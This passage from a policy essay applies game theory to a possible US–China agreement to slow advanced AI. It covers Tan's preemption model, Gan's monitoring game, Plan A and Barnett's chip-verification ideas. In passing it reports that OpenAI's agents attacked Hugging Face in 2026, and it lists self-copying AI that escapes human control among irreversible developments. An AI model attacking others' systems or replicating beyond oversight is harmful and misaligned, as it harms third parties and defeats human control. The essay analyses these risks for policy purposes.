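These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks losing control could mean extinction. The country that is behind is harder to persuade, because it gains most by racing while the leader waits. If the American lead grew, China would therefore have to be more afraid of losing control before it agreed to pause. But the agreement would also depend less on trust, because the United States would be willing to pause even if it doubted that China would comply.

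Much depends on the 15% risk. If a government thinks racing would improve its chances just as much but carries only a 5% risk, the lowest *C* at which two evenly matched countries might both pause rises from 1.6 to 6.8. At a 1% risk, it rises to about 38.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing open letters, polls, President Biden's executive order and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and Trump has since revoked the order. The paper also isn't fully independent of the campaign for a ban. Dung is one of its seven authors, and two of the seven have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 letter against superintelligence.

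### Why more danger might not slow a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe won't stop a race that has already begun. He compares a country that deploys AGI first with one that lets its rival do so. Let π be the chance that the AGI is safe, *V* its value to the winner, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the cost of a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the two countries can expect

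Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A catastrophe would harm both countries equally, so the harm, *D*, cancels out when a country compares leading with following. If π is 80% and *I* is 1, a country will deploy first once *V* exceeds 1.25. But if *D* is 20, it expects to gain from deployment only when *V* exceeds 6.25. When *V* is between 1.25 and 6.25, the country deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Doubling *D* raises the upper threshold to 11.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

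A country that thinks its AI would be safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry, and that reason gets stronger the larger the catastrophe it fears. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It could affect American developers who share Amodei's expectation that Chinese projects would take more risks. Tan's remedies include liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the benefits of winning. If the country that came second received half the benefits, neither country would gain by going first.

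Tan's argument is consistent with the case for a stag hunt, because a country in a stag hunt also races against a rival that won't stop, and Tan begins after the rival has started. He also assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whether one country or two are racing to build it. If a country could lower the risk by withdrawing, *D* would no longer cancel out, and a large enough catastrophe would deter the country from racing.

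### When countries can respond to each other

Each government can change course as it sees what the other does. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, each can hold back now and threaten to race forever if the other cheats. But Abraham and colleagues find that this works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If it may arrive in 2027, a country that cheats has little future cooperation to lose.

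*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances steadily. The danger grows as the best AI gets further ahead of what researchers know how to make safe. When the danger is low, the companies race. In a middle range, they may either race or pace themselves. When the danger is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, and hidden progress makes it harder.

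Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the companies in their model care only about profit. In their main pacing strategy, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance together. Profit-seeking companies might accept that, but Trump and Amodei both want to keep the American lead.

### What the governments believe

The favorable results depend on both governments thinking that racing is dangerous. But Trump said in September that people were warning of things that won't happen, and China's minister of state security left loss of control out of his list of six main risks. If only one government were worried, both would probably still race. For example, if China ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, it would race whatever the United States did, and the United States, knowing this, would race too even if it preferred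 joint restraint.

If two governments see almost no danger and expect the winner to gain more than the loser loses, both may prefer a race over joint restraint. They would then be in what is called deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. By their own estimates they would gain nothing from an agreement, although they could be wrong about the danger.

The models also treat each country as if it had one set of aims. But an AI company can profit from a race that is bad for its country, and a president may care more about the next election than about a risk ten years away. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a leader might hope superintelligence would save him from dying of old age, which would make winning worth far more to him than to most citizens. China's ministries and its safety researchers also have different views of the danger.

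### Evidence that would identify the game

The most useful evidence would show what each government would do if it were sure that the other had stopped. Confidential estimates of the risk of losing control of AI would help, because officials have less reason to exaggerate in them than in speeches. Each side's demands in negotiations would also help, because a government that sees the race as a stag hunt mainly needs assurance that its rival is holding back, while one that sees it as a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties to keep both sides from cheating.

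In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the heads of several companies asked for a slowdown that would also apply to their competitors. That fits a stag hunt, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a rule that bound everyone. It would be stronger evidence of a stag hunt if a company kept to a slower pace without any threat of punishment once outside evaluators had confirmed that its competitors were doing the same.

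Governments reacted differently. Washington refused to slow down, and Beijing showed no sign of wanting to, as Tan's model would predict for a race already under way. But the attack did limited damage, and both governments may have thought the danger was small. An accident that frightened both would be a better test. If they kept racing after privately concluding that AI could escape their control, it would be hard to argue that fear alone can produce restraint.

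## Making restraint depend on what China does

Governments that distrust each other can still both limit AI development if each can monitor the other and resume in time. A limit on those terms would contradict premise 6, that no available policy keeps both the limit and the lead. Governments could write such a limit in at least four ways, which require very different amounts of cooperation from China.

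### A limit that lapses

The United States could pass a law that slows its AI laboratories only while it is safely ahead. Suppose the law held them to half speed and lapsed once the best Chinese model came within three months of the best American one. If the lead started at seven months, Epoch AI's average since 2023, and China continued at full speed, the law would last eight months. Researchers would gain four months for safety work, and the United States would still be three months ahead. The law would not need China's agreement, and it would last longer if China slowed down too. The AI Futures Project's idea of relaxing a cap on risk if China sped up is similar.

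Such a law requires someone to measure the gap, and the result depends on the test. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, some analysts thought China might be only weeks behind, which would have ended the law at once. A test of hacking would have kept it in force, because K3 was much further behind in that skill. CAISI, the government's testing body, is the obvious judge, but a president who disliked the law could press it to choose a test that shows a small gap.

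Both sides could also manipulate the gap. Beijing could keep the American limit in force by telling its companies to hold back their best models. An American company that wanted the limit gone could hold back its own best models to make the gap look smaller. Laboratories also finish a model some time before they release it, so a law tied to releases would respond late. The three-month margin has to cover that delay and may be too small.

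### A first step that invites a matching one

A government can also restrain itself first, for a fixed period, and offer to continue if its rival does something comparable. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in America's short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. But an earlier pause in nuclear testing, which the two countries began in 1958 without any inspections, ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union abruptly resumed with a long series of tests.

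For AI, the United States might stop its largest training runs for three months and ask China to do the same. Washington would judge China's response itself, so the scheme would be easy to start and end. But Washington would have to find out whether Chinese companies had really given something up, because Beijing could present a delay caused by the chip shortage as restraint. An American company could do the same with an ordinary gap between training runs.

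A better first step would be hard to fake. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that the two governments tell each other where their major AI data centers are and what their unreleased models can do. This would take no time away from research, and inspectors could use the information later. But anyone planning sabotage could also use the list of data centers to choose targets.

### A commitment that waits for two signatures

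Congress could also pass a limit that takes effect only when China adopts the same one. Until then the law would not slow American laboratories, so the fear of falling behind is not by itself a reason to oppose it. Someone who still objected would have to believe that China would adopt the limit and then cheat, or that a slowdown is a bad idea even if China joins.

Before the limit takes effect, Washington only needs to know whether Beijing has signed. Once the limit is in effect, someone has to check that both countries comply, and the two-signature rule doesn't help with that.

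The main way to abuse a conditional promise is to make it expecting that it will never apply. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The United States and China have both signed it but not ratified it. A limit on AI would need only two countries, but either could still use the other's delay as an excuse. Even so, a conditional offer would make Beijing accept or refuse in public, which it avoided doing in September.

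### Plan A and what inspectors would check

A pause of several years would need a verified treaty. The AI Futures Project describes one called Plan A. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and companies train models only in audited clusters. The two countries also make their research transparent.

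The dates already look late because, by the same group's November forecast, AI may well pass that level before 2028, more than a year before the two governments are supposed to agree.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains what inspectors would look for in a similar agreement. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. Stopping a country from training a dangerous model is therefore much easier than stopping it from using one. In his plan, governments would move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centers and forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, while existing models stayed in use. Devices on the chips would show whether the chips were training a model or running one.

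New chips are fairly easy to track because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to find, and smuggled ones may leave no records. If a country had 10 million AI chips and declared 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for a secret frontier training run. If neither side trusted the monitoring devices, each could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that no power was reaching them, but both would also lose the use of their existing AI.

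Inspectors would report what they found, but each government would decide whether the other had broken the treaty and whether to restart. A government could abuse this arrangement by buying up chips before the counting began, declaring its military data centers off limits, sending spies as inspectors, or using a minor violation as a pretext for leaving.

### Gan's agreement game

An agreement doesn't need much trust if neither side would gain by cheating. Gan tests this with a game in which a leader and a follower, here the United States and China, agree to pause and share a monitoring system. Each then secretly decides whether to keep its word. The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the American payoff is listed first.

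| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **US advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan assumed the values behind these payoffs and says they aren't based on evidence. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of advanced AI is worth 4, which they share equally unless one cheats successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is therefore 90% of 3 (1 for survival plus 2 for its share of control), minus 0.2, which is 2.5.

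Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, so neither will accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than 1.5. A country that cheats on the pause gets 3.2 if the other side finds out too late. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheater gets only 1.0. Once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32%, the average payoff from cheating falls to 2.5, so a country no longer gains by cheating.

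The monitoring needed to reach 32% depends on the response window, the time the other country has to act before the cheating succeeds. For an American government watching China, this is how long a secret Chinese program would need to draw level with the paused American one. If discoveries come at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of at least one in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires

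m ≥ 0.383 / w

In Gan's example, each unit of monitoring (*m*) lowers a country's payoff by 27, so a country will accept at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 units. That is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months. The countries will accept enough monitoring to deter cheating if the window is longer, but would rather race if it is shorter.

The window starts at 12 months, the catch-up time that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. It then shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, even though neither is building better models and the gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret program that begins in the second year has far more chips than one that begins on the first day, and it catches up faster.

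| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement lasts until month 18.9. At month 24 monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would be left with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from a race. A fixed deadline for detecting cheating would also fail, because discovering a secret program after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year later China would need less than nine months to catch up.

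The date moves a long way when Gan changes the assumptions.

| Change to the example | The agreement lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
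| China's time to answer American cheating also shrinks | Month 12.4 |
| China gets 41% of its progress from diffusion, not 81% | Month 2.5 |
| China has as much compute as the United States | It never starts |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, longer than any of these. Gan's example assumes a pause of 36 months, but the problem would be the same. In Gan's model, the window shrinks because compute grows, so a treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep it from shrinking. The freeze would leave fewer chips for running existing AI. Without it, Plan A would need monitoring that keeps getting cheaper or safety research valuable enough to make both countries want to stay in the pause.

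Parrack's estimate of Chinese research speed makes an agreement look less workable. If China needed about seven months to catch up, the window would be barely long enough even on the first day of the agreement.

A real government might also want far more than a 32% chance of discovering cheating. That chance is enough to deter a rival who cares only about the average outcome, but a rival who cheats anyway would succeed about two times in three. To have a 90% chance of catching a secret Chinese program in time, each country would have to give up about 5.2 even at the start, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

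The threat to restart also has to be believable. It is in the example, because joining a race late is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. But in Gan's main scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the United States would rather stay paused even after catching China cheating, and Chinese leaders could work this out. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. An agreement could then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

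Gan may make agreements look harder than they are by counting Chinese cheating as successful if China passes the paused American AI systems. But in Gan's model, the United States still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts on schedule, so this kind of cheating gains China little if only finishing first matters. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so two governments that expect each other to race will race even where an agreement could hold.

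### Why restraint may get harder with time

Gan's window shrinks during an agreement. Barnett argues that governments may also lose the chance to make one. He lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain and rates how easily governments could reverse each. The political ones include some of the most reversible, such as a country's refusal to allow inspections. He considers five technical ones almost impossible to undo:

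- more efficient methods of training
- new kinds of AI that need far less compute
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of an AI that can survive and copy itself without human help

A limit on compute works only while dangerous models need a lot of it, and better methods reduce how much they need. Estimates of that reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 41 after five years, the length of Plan A's pause, if training took equally long. At the highest, it would take three chips after only two years. Barnett therefore thinks that a pause of more than a few months would have to restrict some research as well. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and because few people can advance the frontier, others might notice if a government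 recruited them for a secret program. This monitoring would be much less effective once AI did the research.

A dangerous model can't be reliably destroyed either. The trained parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, roughly what an ordinary portable drive holds, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to its rival.

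Barnett recommends tracking chips now, keeping their production in a few places, and paying for research on monitoring. None of this would slow an American laboratory much. But Washington's chip controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would make new chips harder to count. Barnett favors controls on chipmaking equipment because they delay the building of that supply chain.

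His institute has long wanted AI development to stop, and he admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Waiting might also help, because monitoring technology could improve and a serious accident might persuade leaders to accept inspections they would refuse today. But if Barnett is right about which changes are permanent, a government that waits for an accident may leave its inspectors with too much to look for.

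### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about slowing it down. On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. The next day both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's announcement still called it artificial intelligence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set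 up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models and to discuss keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

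Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. AsiaOne's account mentions no result from the AI dialogue and no alert sent through the channel. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

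These steps could still help with conditional restraint. If the governments agreed on how to test advanced models, they would have a common measure of the gap between them, which is necessary for a limit that can lapse. The incident channel is less useful because it depends on each country to report its own accidents. It could not have warned of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not noticed the attack. The military agreement is even harder to check, since an outsider can rarely tell whether a person or a machine made a decision.

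### Trust and verification

Skeptics doubt that inspectors would find a forbidden training run. Barnett replies that inspectors would have other evidence, such as satellite images, power supplies and records of chip purchases. This evidence is good for finding an undeclared data center, but it would not show what a declared one was doing. Inspectors need the monitoring devices for that, and Barnett says these have not advanced far beyond prototypes and would have to withstand attacks by governments.

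Either government might also refuse to let the inspectors in. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. An inspector who learns what a data center is running may also learn how to copy it or where to attack it. Gan's game leaves out this risk, so its payoffs may overstate how attractive an agreement would be.

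Supporters of verification point to the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. The two countries inspected each other directly, so a similar arrangement for AI would not need the international agency that Speaker Johnson rejects. The precedent is limited because inspectors could count missiles without learning much about how to build better ones, whereas a model's trained parameters are both the weapon and its design. A device that shows only whether chips are training would reveal much less, which is another reason a treaty depends on monitoring that nobody has finished building.

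Good relations between leaders can't replace this. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as they were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, so under Plan A's timetable another president would probably have to sign the agreement, and several would have to keep it.

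Beijing may also want something in return, and looser chip controls would be an obvious request. On Gan's figures, loosening them could prevent an agreement, because a China with as much compute as the United States would catch up too soon for one to start. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible again by reducing the shortest workable window to about three and a half months.
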